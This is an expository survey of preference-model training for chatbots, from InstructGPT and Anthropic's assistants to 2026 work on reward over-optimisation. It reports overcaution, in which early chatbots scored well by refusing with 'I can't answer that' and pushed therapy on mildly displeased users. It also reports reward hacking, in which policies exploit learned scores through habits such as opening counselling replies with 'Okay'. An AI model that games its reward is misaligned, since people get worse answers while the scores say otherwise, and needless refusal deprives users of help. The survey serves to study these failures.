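Contractors preferred replies from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-size InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Training the model to imitate the written answers accounted for part of the improvement, and training it on the preference score added more.

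For testing, contractors also answered separate questions, such as whether a reply made something up or ignored a stated limit, but the reward came only from the rankings. Contractors put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. The score therefore reflected a slightly different goal from the one the researchers said they cared about most.

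### Two replies at every turn

Anthropic had built a version for open-ended chat a few months earlier. In Askell, Bai and colleagues' *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a person asked for help with any text-based task, saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. The researchers used about 6,000 such choices to rank their models. They also trained preference models on other data and mentioned that a chatbot could be trained on the scores, but did not yet do this.

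The main concern of "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" was the cost of collecting human choices. The paper found that a preference model needed fewer of them if it was first trained on millions of ready-made pairs of better and worse text, built from Stack Exchange, Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism. This helped even when the later task was quite different, such as judging summaries. Preference models also did much better than models trained only to imitate good examples when quality was a matter of degree, but hardly better when an answer was simply right or wrong, such as code that passes or fails its tests.

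More training data can't make up for raters who miss differences. Raters preferred larger models up to 13 billion parameters, but barely distinguished 13-billion-parameter models from 52-billion-parameter ones. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two sizes were equally capable. They attributed the result to the raters' limited training and to pay that encouraged them to finish quickly.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a preference model to train a chatbot. Raters again saw two replies at each turn, and the one they picked became part of the conversation. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Others tried to provoke the chatbot into doing harm and picked the more harmful reply, which the preference model learned to score lower. Raters mostly decided for themselves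 what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They made about 118,000 choices for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

A preference model trained mainly on one of the two kinds of choice did much worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the most harmful one. Training on both worked, especially with large models. But when raters picked the more harmful reply, the conversation got worse from turn to turn, and the training data seldom included a really good answer to a harmful request. A reply such as "I can't answer that" could score very well. Early versions of the chatbot recommended therapy to people who expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues planned to ask raters for the best reply in future, and in the meantime they trained the policy on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

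They also tested whether the formula turned the scores into accurate probabilities. For a preference model trained only on helpfulness, the predicted probabilities closely matched how often raters preferred one reply to another. When trained on both kinds of data, the model was slightly under-confident. Predictions became less reliable for high-scoring replies, because the model had seen few of them, and training steers the policy towards such replies.

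For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues had raters compare replies from newly trained policies roughly once a week, and retrained the preference model on the results. To check whether fresh comparisons helped beyond adding data, they trained two policies with datasets of the same size, about 44,000 choices each. One dataset contained only choices between replies from the original model. The other was an even mixture of those, choices between replies that an early preference model had selected, and choices between replies from the trained policies. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. This is better evidence for fresh comparisons than the summary experiment of 2019, because it held the amount of data and the settings equal. The choices also became harder to predict as the replies improved. The final preference model correctly predicted 74% of choices between the original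 model's replies, but only 67% of those between replies from the trained policies.

The KL penalty had shrunk to almost nothing. Bai and colleagues set its weight at 0.001, and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty took less than 0.1 off the score. When two responses differ by 0.1, the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one is only 52.5%. Bai and colleagues said the penalty might be unnecessary, though the 2019 chatbots had written gibberish without one. Presumably the policy's output stayed readable mainly because training stopped early enough and the preference model was a large language model that could detect bad English.

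### Named qualities and written rules

Google trained LaMDA, a chatbot with up to 137 billion parameters, using ratings of individual replies rather than comparisons between them, and without reinforcement learning. Workers chatted with it about anything for 14 to 30 turns, and other workers answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, collected these labels for 6,400 conversations and trained the model to predict them. They did the same for a list of safety aims. LaMDA then wrote several candidate replies, discarded those with poor safety scores and gave the one with the best quality scores.

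Scoring named qualities lets a developer see what went wrong with a reply. Thoppilan and colleagues used low scores on particular measures to decide what to fix. But somebody has to think of every quality. Google's previous chatbot had used only sensibleness and specificity, and as chatbots improved, these stopped being enough. "You can throw a ball by first picking it up and then throwing it" is sensible and specific, but useless to anyone who wants to learn to throw, so Thoppilan and colleagues added interestingness. A rater who saw that answer next to a proper explanation would pick the explanation, and nobody would have to name what the first answer lacked.

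DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot for answering factual questions, used both kinds of judgment. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave raters two jobs. In the first, raters typically saw an unfinished conversation with four possible replies, two of them shown with evidence from a web search, and picked the best. In the second, they saw one of 23 written rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to make Sparrow break it and reported whether it had. The researchers trained one model on the choices to score replies, and another on the reports to estimate the probability that a conversation broke a given rule.

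Glaese and colleagues also gave some meaning to each reply's preference score, not just to the differences between scores. Raters could mark all the replies in a comparison as poor, and training then pushed those replies' scores below zero. Each comparison also included a random reply from another conversation, which taught the model to penalise off-topic answers.

The researchers put the preference score and the average of the rule scores on the same scale, then added them to get the reward for each of Sparrow's replies. They also included hand-written rewards for valid format and brevity. Sparrow trained partly in self-play, writing both the user's messages and its own in conversations of up to 12 messages. One of the 2019 bots had settled on a single question, and a KL penalty kept Sparrow from similarly settling on a single high-scoring reply.

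When answering people, Sparrow could also write eight candidates and choose the one with the highest value of

[ e^r / (e^r + e^r̄) ] × (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_n)^(1/n)

Here r is the preference score, r̄ is the average preference score, and each s is the estimated probability that the reply follows one rule. The first part is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater would prefer the reply to an average one. The second part penalizes a single broken rule only lightly. With 23 rules, a reply that almost certainly breaks one of them (s = 0.01) and follows the rest loses about 18% of its value.

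Training on the preference score alone made raters like the replies much more, but also made Sparrow break rules more often. Adding the rule scores or putting hostile questions in the training conversations reduced the rule-breaking, and doing both worked best. When Sparrow was trained with both rewards and chose among eight candidate replies, people who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. Sparrow did not get better at following some rules, including those against medical advice, stereotypes and insults. Glaese and colleagues noted that they had collected less data on these rules, and that many raters who picked the best replies had never done the rule task, so these raters may have picked rule-breaking replies without realising it.

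### Preference models in 2025 and 2026

Preference models no longer supply most of the reward in training large language models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes the current standard as rewards from programs that check an answer, for example by testing computer code. Developers can train on these rewards for much longer before the policy starts to exploit them. Where no program can check the answer, many developers now use rubrics, written criteria that a language model applies to each reply.

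Preference models are still used for open-ended tasks such as counselling and fiction. Baldo and colleagues argue that people's choices carry information that is hard to write down, while a rubric, like the hand-written reward formulas of 2016, rewards only what its writers thought of.

The scoring formula has hardly changed. Baldo and colleagues used Bradley–Terry models for both counselling and fiction, the first trained on preferences drawn from clinical psychologists' judgments and the second on readers' choices between stories. The policy wrote 16 replies to each message, and training compared each reply's reward with the average for those 16. If three replies score 2, 1 and 0, they count as +1, 0 and −1, and adding 5 to all three scores leaves those values the same. The baseline now comes from replies to the same message, which suits Bradley–Terry scores because only the differences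 between them have meaning.

The reward is the preference model's score minus a penalty for habits that the model seems to score too highly. Every five training steps, a second language model checks a sample of the policy's replies for such habits and adds a description of each one to a list. In counselling, one such habit was starting replies with "Okay". A third model then checks every new reply against the list, and each match takes 0.5 off the score.

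## Why preference models replaced the formulas

By 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had all trained assistants on preference scores. The argument for doing this, instead of writing better formulas, has four premises:

1. Nobody can write a formula that covers what makes a conversation good.
2. People can tell the better of two replies reliably enough to learn from.
3. A model can learn that judgment and apply it to new replies.
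4. Training on the learned score therefore gives better conversation than training on a formula.

The evidence is weaker for the later items on the list. The best direct comparison of the two kinds of reward used summaries, not chat. Language models also improved during the same years, which may explain some of the gains.

### Formulas against human ratings

Li and colleagues conceded in 2016 that a hand-written reward couldn't cover everything that matters in a conversation. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, published the same year, Liu, Lowe and colleagues measured how closely some standard formulas matched human judgment. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, and collected five possible next lines for each: one random line from elsewhere, one written by a person for the study, and three supplied by programs.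 Volunteers rated every line from 1 to 5. The formulas scored the same lines by comparing them with what the speaker had actually said next.

| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings, Twitter | Rank correlation with ratings, Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words and word pairs (a form of BLEU) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Shared words, including synonyms (METEOR) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Longest shared series of words (ROUGE) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
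| Similarity of average word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half the volunteers against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On the Ubuntu data, none of the formulas' scores correlated significantly with the volunteers' ratings. The volunteers agreed closely with one another, so the problem was the formulas. In one example, a speaker suggests going to see a movie. "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" is a good answer, but it gets a BLEU score of 0 because it shares no words with the real answer, "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." Even the highest correlation in the table was partly accidental, since it fell from 0.36 to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words such as "the".

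This is strong evidence against word overlap, but weaker evidence against formulas in general, because Liu and colleagues didn't test anything like the 2016 self-play reward, which didn't use recorded replies. The trouble Saleh, Jaques and their colleagues had with rewards for questions and similarity is more direct evidence about such formulas.

A much later result complicates the case against even word-overlap measures such as BLEU. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers to the same request. With five reference answers per request, all written by language models, BLEU picked the answer people preferred 74.2% of the time. Two strong preference models did so 76.7% and 77.6% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger one.) Always picking the longer answer would have matched people's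 preference 65.1% of the time.

BLEU's agreement depended mostly on the quality of the reference answers. It was above 72% with a single reference from a leading model, but 60.9% with one from a very small model, which was worse than picking the longer answer. The leading models had themselves been through preference training, so a formula that rewards similarity to their answers depends indirectly on the method it is competing with. The requests also tended to have right answers and expected formats, unlike small talk. A simple formula can therefore work well when it has good reference answers, but nobody has shown that one can work well for open conversation.

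### How often raters agree

In the 2019 summary experiment, Ziegler and colleagues found that raters often rewarded copying and that the raters' idea of a good summary differed from the researchers' own. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues again used Reddit posts but worked much more closely with the raters. The researchers trained raters on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room, paid them by the hour and dismissed the weakest. Raters also wrote down what they understood from each summary before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguous wording.

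After all this, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. Agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least skilled raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. When the researchers discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from details that one person missed, although people may also give way to each other in discussion.

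Recent agreement figures are no higher. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher for law and science than for art and daily life. People don't always agree with themselves, either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days and picked the same reply 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called the reply "much better", and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the pattern is what one would expect if many pairs are nearly tied.

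Is 72% agreement enough to learn from? Suppose that every rater has the same chance *q* of picking the reply that most people would pick. Two raters agree if both pick it or both miss it, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If agreement is 72%, *q* is about 83%. A majority vote of three raters would then pick the generally preferred reply about 92% of the time and match a fourth rater 78% of the time. This fits Stiennon and colleagues' finding that, on comparisons with enough votes, taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

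Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows why noisy choices can be good training data. Independent mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, so a model can learn what most raters would choose. More data doesn't correct mistakes that raters share. If most of them prefer copied sentences, as they did in 2019, the model will only learn that preference more precisely.

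### How often a model agrees with raters

Stiennon and colleagues compared their 6.7-billion-parameter preference model with individual raters and simple formulas. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which the model, rater or formula named at the top of the column agreed with a rater. ROUGE, one of the formulas, scores a summary by the wording it shares with a human-written one.

| Where both summaries came from | Another rater | Preference model | ROUGE | Picking the longer one |
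|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that imitated human summaries, Reddit | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| Large model that imitated human summaries, Reddit | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Large model after preference training, Reddit | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| Large model that imitated human summaries, news | 66.9% | 66.5% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

The preference model agreed with raters about as often as they agreed with one another, even on news articles, though it was trained only on Reddit posts. The third row matters most for training because a reward has to score the policy's own output. The preference model's agreement with raters dropped to 62.3% on these summaries, but raters also found them harder to tell apart. ROUGE's agreement with raters dropped to chance level.

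Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Accuracies in later experiments fall in the same range or a little above it. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which repeated the Reddit work, reports accuracies rising from 63% to 69% as the model grew. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 71.0% and 75.6% agreement with people for two fairly small preference models. GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, reached 74.3% on the same comparisons.

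A model can agree with a rater more often than two raters agree with each other, although some researchers, including those behind the 2026 study of research reports, treat agreement between raters as a ceiling for any model. In the simple calculation above, two raters agree only 72% of the time, but a model that always picked the generally preferred reply would agree with a single rater 83% of the time. Models that stop near 70% may therefore still have a good deal to learn.

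An average can also hide specific weaknesses. Stiennon and colleagues tested their models on pairs where one summary was clearly worse. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the large model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When people made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher nearly as often as human judges did. But when the edit shortened the summary, the model scored it higher only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges. It also scored a post's title written twice above the same title written once in about 42% of cases.

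The smaller model had a weakness familiar from the question rewards of 2019. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, it scored the human summary higher with "What should I do?" added at the end 66% of the time. Many of the posts in its training data did ask for advice, and the model had learned something close to a reward for questions, though nobody had written one. The larger model made this mistake about a quarter of the time.

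### The same model with two rewards

A score that agrees with raters on ordinary replies may still fail as a reward, because training searches for replies that score unusually well. Stiennon and colleagues tested this without reinforcement learning. A language model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote up to 2,048 summaries of the same post, and a program kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more summaries optimized the score more strongly. They used ROUGE and three preference models as scores, and had people judge the selected summaries.

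Selecting by ROUGE improved quality at first, but quality peaked early and at a much lower level than with any of the preference models, then fell much faster. Selecting or training too hard on a preference score also eventually does harm. ROUGE did worse even though it compared each candidate with the human-written summary of the same post, while the preference models scored candidates using only the post.

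All the candidate summaries came from the same language model, so neither better pretraining nor a KL penalty can explain the difference between the scores. That makes this the cleanest comparison available, but it covers summaries of single posts, not chat, where a reply also affects what the other person says next. ROUGE is also a fairly weak baseline. It rewards similarity to a human summary, but raters preferred the trained models' summaries to the human ones, so beyond some point a summary can improve only by differing more from the reference. Finally, the outcome was decided by human preferences, which the preference models had learned to predict.

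The result has also appeared in training, not just selection. Stiennon and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which Böhm and colleagues trained one summarising model on a score learned from human ratings and another on ROUGE. Judges preferred the first model's summaries.

Other comparisons found smaller differences. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues trained two models to write a sentence containing a given set of words. One model's reward was METEOR, and the other's came from a preference model trained on human choices on only 417 pairs. People preferred the sentences from the model trained with the preference reward in 682 cases and those from the METEOR-trained model in 587. The difference is statistically significant, but it is a win rate of about 54%.

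Chang and colleagues came closest to a modern version of the test. They trained each of three language models to follow instructions, once with a preference model as the reward and once with BLEU. The figures are average scores on four sets of difficult requests.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitating the reference answers | BLEU as reward | Preference model as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
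| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

The preference model beat the formula on both Qwen models and was slightly behind it on Llama, where plain imitation beat both methods. Human judges also found the outputs about equally good. To check whether training would help with any reward at all, Chang and colleagues trained the Qwen models on random scores. The larger model reached only 35.3, and the smaller one got worse. So the reward mattered, but a good formula with good reference answers did nearly as well as a preference model. Like the agreement figures, this result doesn't extend easily to chat, where most messages have many good replies and few of them share much wording.

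### What pretraining and the KL penalty contributed

The chatbots of 2016 and 2022 differed in much more than the source of their reward. The later ones started as language models trained on vast amounts of text, and most were then fine-tuned with a KL penalty. Perhaps formulas would have worked well enough with the same pretraining and penalty.

Ramamurthy and colleagues provide some evidence on this for dialogue. They started with GPT-2 and used 35,000 examples of everyday conversation. A quarter of the reward came from the METEOR score, and the rest depended on whether the reply had the same purpose as the real one, such as asking a question or giving information. Training included a KL penalty. Raters then judged 100 replies from each chatbot on a five-point scale. The masked method in the table is the researchers' own variant, which also stops the policy from choosing words that a recent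 copy of it considers unlikely.

| Training | Coherence | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 3.84 | 3.20 |
| Imitating human replies | 3.96 | 3.59 |
| Reward, standard method | 4.18 | 3.32 |
| Reward, masked method | 4.18 | 3.35 |
| Imitation, then reward, standard method | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Imitation, then reward, masked method | 4.13 | 3.58 |

Reward training made GPT-2's replies clearly more coherent, and they didn't collapse into one repeated question. Jaques and colleagues had much worse results in 2019 and 2020, when every chatbot they trained on formulas rated below its starting model. But the gain in quality over plain GPT-2 was not significant, and imitation alone gave significantly better quality than reward alone. The paper's summary of results lists dialogue as a task where people preferred reward training to imitation, but that is true only of coherence. Raters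 also agreed poorly with one another on this task, so the smaller differences mean little.

This reward wasn't much like the 2016 formulas, since both of its parts compared the reply with a real one. A policy couldn't score well by constantly asking questions if the people in the recordings were giving information. Some of the good behaviour may therefore come from the reward rather than pretraining.

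In another of their experiments, the task was to continue a film review as positively as possible. Without the KL penalty, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.60 to 0.84, but the text became less natural. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 33.8 to 41.9. The penalty depends on a decent starting model, though. On tasks that the pretrained model did badly, a policy kept close to that model learned to repeat parts of its input. Starting from a model that had first imitated human examples fixed this.

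The best evidence for the rival explanation comes from an even cruder formula. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, replaced the preference model with a reward that depends only on length:

r = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is the target length, set at 120 tokens for dialogue. The reward is 1 for a reply of exactly that length and falls as the reply gets shorter or longer, regardless of what it says. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on this reward and on ordinary preference scores. The percentages show how often judges preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's.

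| Task | Preference model | Length formula | Length formula without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% | 53% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 58% |
| Dialogue | 63% | 64% | 51% |

A formula that rewarded only length did as well as a preference model, though in dialogue it did so only with the KL penalty. Length alone can't explain this. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight replies from the starting model, the dialogue replies were longer than those of the model trained on length, but won only 52% of the time. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive text.

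These results are less damaging to preference models than they look. The judges were language models simulating human raters, and such judges may favour long answers. A program, not people, produced the dialogue preferences by prompting a model for better and worse replies. People made the choices for the general questions, but the preference model predicted only 61.5% of them, which is poor by the standards of the summary work. Singhal and colleagues showed that a weak preference model may add very little to a pretrained model, a KL penalty and a sensible length.

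Pretraining and the penalty probably explain most of why reward training stopped producing gibberish, but they don't explain why choosing among the same summaries by ROUGE gave worse results than choosing by a preference score. Pretraining is also part of why preference models work, because they are built from pretrained language models and become more accurate as those models get larger. It might have improved the 2016 formulas too. Two of the three used word probabilities from networks trained on film subtitles, and a modern language model would estimate much more accurately whether a reply fits a message or invites a dull response.

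### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained the same modern chatbot once with hand-written rewards like those of 2016 and once with a preference model, and then had people compare the results. The experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers would train four copies of one pretrained model on the same opening messages. The first would use the three formulas of Li and colleagues, with probabilities from a current language model and a repetition check covering the whole conversation. The second would use a preference model trained on human choices, the third would use the length formula, and the fourth would only imitate good replies. The researchers would need to put as much effort into tuning the formulas as into tuning the preference model.

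The copies should also be compared at equal KL divergence from the starting model, and at several distances. Otherwise one reward might look better only because its larger values pushed the policy further. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses a helpful standard, counting a hand-written reward as a success only if a separate "ground truth" reward keeps rising along with it. Here, human judgments would replace that second reward.

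People would have to chat with the copies for many turns without knowing which was which. They should not be the people who trained the preference model, and some of the tests should measure things other than preference, such as accuracy. Detecting a 55% to 45% advantage would take about 800 comparisons for each pair of chatbots, far fewer than the tens of thousands that developers collect for training. If the formulas did as well as the preference model, pretraining and the KL penalty would deserve most of the credit for better chatbots. If the formulas did worse even at small distances, the source of the reward would deserve much more of the credit.

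### One method for every task

Developers had practical reasons to replace formulas with preference models. Ramamurthy and colleagues assembled seven language tasks and had to find suitable measures for each. Writing positive reviews required a sentiment score, summarizing required a check against the article, and describing tables required a check against the table. Preference models can be trained with the same procedure for each task, using different examples. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the procedure could work for any task where people can compare samples, and named dialogue, translation, question answering, speech and music. A company whose customers might ask for almost anything could hardly write a separate formula for every kind of request.

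The method takes a lot of labour and computation. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of raters' time, and training their larger policy took about 320 days of processor time, spread over many processors. BLEU can score replies up to 48 times as fast as the preference model that Chang and colleagues used. But raters don't need to know how to program or what a reward is. Stiennon and colleagues hired theirs through a freelancing website and two labelling companies. When a chatbot's replies develop a recurring fault, raters can start choosing against it as soon as they notice it.

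## What happens when training pushes a preference model's score too far

*Over-optimisation* means continuing to train after quality has stopped rising with the reward. It can happen because the preference model stays fixed between rounds of comparisons while the policy keeps changing. Training can then move the policy towards replies that the model scores too highly, and raters can't choose against a fault until they have seen it. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries got worse in this way when they selected too strongly for a high preference score.

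### Two curves

Measuring this with people is expensive because each point on the curve needs many ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter preference model from OpenAI's InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the "true" quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of these labels. The researchers then optimised replies for a small model's score and checked how the large model scored them.

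They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. The true score, counted from the starting model's average, followed one curve when a program picked the best of *n* replies and another under reinforcement learning:

R = d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n selection

R = d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

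The number *a* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *b* sets how soon it starts to fall. For selection, the slope is a − 2bd, so quality peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the peak is at d = 5, where quality is 2.5 above the start. At d = 10 quality is back to its starting level, and beyond that the replies are worse than the starting model's.

These values are only illustrative. Picking the best of *n* replies gives d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 2.4 for 1,000 replies and 3.2 for 60,000. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion replies. Gao and colleagues fitted the selection curve to runs with up to 1,000 replies, then tried 60,000, and the result matched the curve.

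Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks at *d* = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at 2.7 times that distance. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, quality peaks at *d* = 2.7 and returns to its starting level at *d* = 7.4. The curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needs a much larger *d* than selection to achieve the same improvement, so *d* is a poor way to compare the two methods.

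Part of the shortfall comes from noise. Suppose a learned score equals true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing high-scoring answers then also favors answers whose errors raise their scores. If quality and error vary equally, on average only half of any rise in the score reflects better quality. This noise only slows improvement, but quality falls when training keeps pushing answers in a direction that the score wrongly rewards. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the preference model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

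Larger preference models had a smaller *b*, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, although fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than none. Making the policy larger didn't bring the peak forward, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance.

At any given distance from the starting model, true quality was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Stopping early is a reasonable remedy, but it requires finding where true quality peaks, and the preference model's score can't be used to find that point because it keeps rising afterward.

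The reinforcement-learning curve also suggests why fresh comparisons help. If developers cover the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds and train a new preference model before each, every round restarts on the steep part of the curve, and the total becomes

R = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

With *a* at 1, *b* at 0.5 and *d* at 4, one long round gives 1.2 and four short ones give 4.0. This assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short.

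### What more comparisons can buy

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. In their theory, the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of quality among possible replies, K is the KL divergence that developers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible replies that could answer a given message. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies. In this theory, the comparisons carry no information about any other reply, so a policy can at most find the best of those 2M. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With p at 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also implies that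 developers should increase K only as fast as the logarithm of M.

The experiments fit this well. A 70-billion-parameter preference model stood in for the raters, much smaller models were trained on its choices, and a program selected from up to 8,192 replies. The peak gain grew as a constant plus a multiple of the square root of log M. For the smallest model, log M fit almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns.

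The "true" score in both studies was itself a model, so the curves show how a small preference model departs from a large one. They don't capture errors that the large model shares with the small one or with human raters. Gao and colleagues named this as their main limitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers *direct preference training*, which adjusts the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these results, with quality measured by GPT-4's choices, so removing the separate reward model didn't avoid the problem.

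### The counsellor that said "Okay"

Baldo and colleagues observed over-optimisation in a realistic setting in 2026. Their policy, a 35-billion-parameter language model, wrote a counsellor's next reply in conversations about mental health, and the model trained on psychologists' preferences supplied the reward. Training ran for 200 steps of 512 replies each. They measured quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays 50 different patients for ten turns each and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6 on five criteria. They repeated the experiment with short stories, using a benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

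| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Preference score with changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In the first row, the preference score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. About half of the fall in counselling came from one criterion, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and formulaic structure. Its rating dropped from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to an average of 2.52 late in training, while the rating for clinical accuracy and competence fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

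The share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none at the start of training to about 60% by the end. Replies also grew longer, asked several questions at once and often ended by offering two options. When asked what had made them smile, one person described having ice cream with their wife after her dentist's appointment. The bot asked what she had been like "on that first date", though nobody had mentioned a first date, and then whether the person would rather talk about family or something else.

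Baldo and colleagues tried two changes that might have removed such habits. In one, the policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, and the preference model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context. If three replies had begun with "Okay", the preference model could, in principle, score a fourth that did the same lower. But the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward climbed, and several of the same habits came back.

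The other remedy was to correct the preference model. The researchers built about 15,000 new pairs from replies written during training. The better reply in each pair had a high score and none of the known bad habits, and the worse one had at least one of those habits. The researchers then trained a new preference model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so examples. Its accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old model. A policy trained on the new model's score still got worse on the benchmark, but its bad habits were mostly different. It praised patients' remarks as "really useful", ended conversations with fragments such as "Night." and asked how an exercise had felt before the patient had done it.

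Test accuracy barely changed even though a third of the training data now targeted the known exploits, presumably because ordinary replies seldom contain them. Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a preference model will work as a reward in training. The new exploits also suggest that the preference model had many weak spots, and that the model being trained learned to exploit others after the researchers fixed some.

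### Penalties that change during training

In the method behind the second row of the table, a reviewing model lists flaws during training, and each listed flaw found in a reply takes 0.5 off its preference score. The reviewing model reads 32 replies at a time, labelled by whether they scored above or below the average for the same message. It looks for flaws in the high-scoring replies, because training already discourages the others. It can add one new penalty at a time, and only if it finds the flaw in replies to at least two different messages. The method drops a penalty when no reply in a training step triggers it.

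The list of penalties for counselling grew to 20. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, while the most common ones persisted at low rates. "Okay" spread as it had without penalties until a penalty covering it was added. At the end, Baldo and colleagues checked both policies for all 20 habits. Replies from the policy trained on the preference score alone averaged more than four of them, while replies from the penalised policy averaged fewer than two.

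The penalised policy had a lower preference score than the other policy late in training, 0.92 against 1.00, but did better on the benchmark. Its final benchmark score also beat the other policy's best, so the method did more than delay the decline, and stopping the other policy's training early would not have matched it. The penalised policy's benchmark score still fell from 3.92 to 3.80.

The same language model proposed the penalties and rated the conversations, which could have favoured the method. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same conversations, and the penalised policy led by 0.45 to 0.64 late in training by all three models' ratings. No people judged the results. Four of the 20 penalties punish explaining why an exercise works, in slightly different words, although another check was supposed to reject duplicates. If all four were active at once, a reply that explained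 why a breathing exercise works could lose 2 points, more than the policy's average score. The method also cannot act on a habit until it has begun to spread.

### Longer replies

Many of these habits resemble ones that researchers had already seen in chatbots trained on formulas, such as the repeated questions and maximum-length replies of 2019. Of these habits, researchers have measured length most thoroughly. Singhal and colleagues showed that a reward for length alone could match a weak preference model. They also measured how much ordinary preference training raised scores for reasons other than length, by sorting replies into groups of similar length and comparing scores before and after training within each group.

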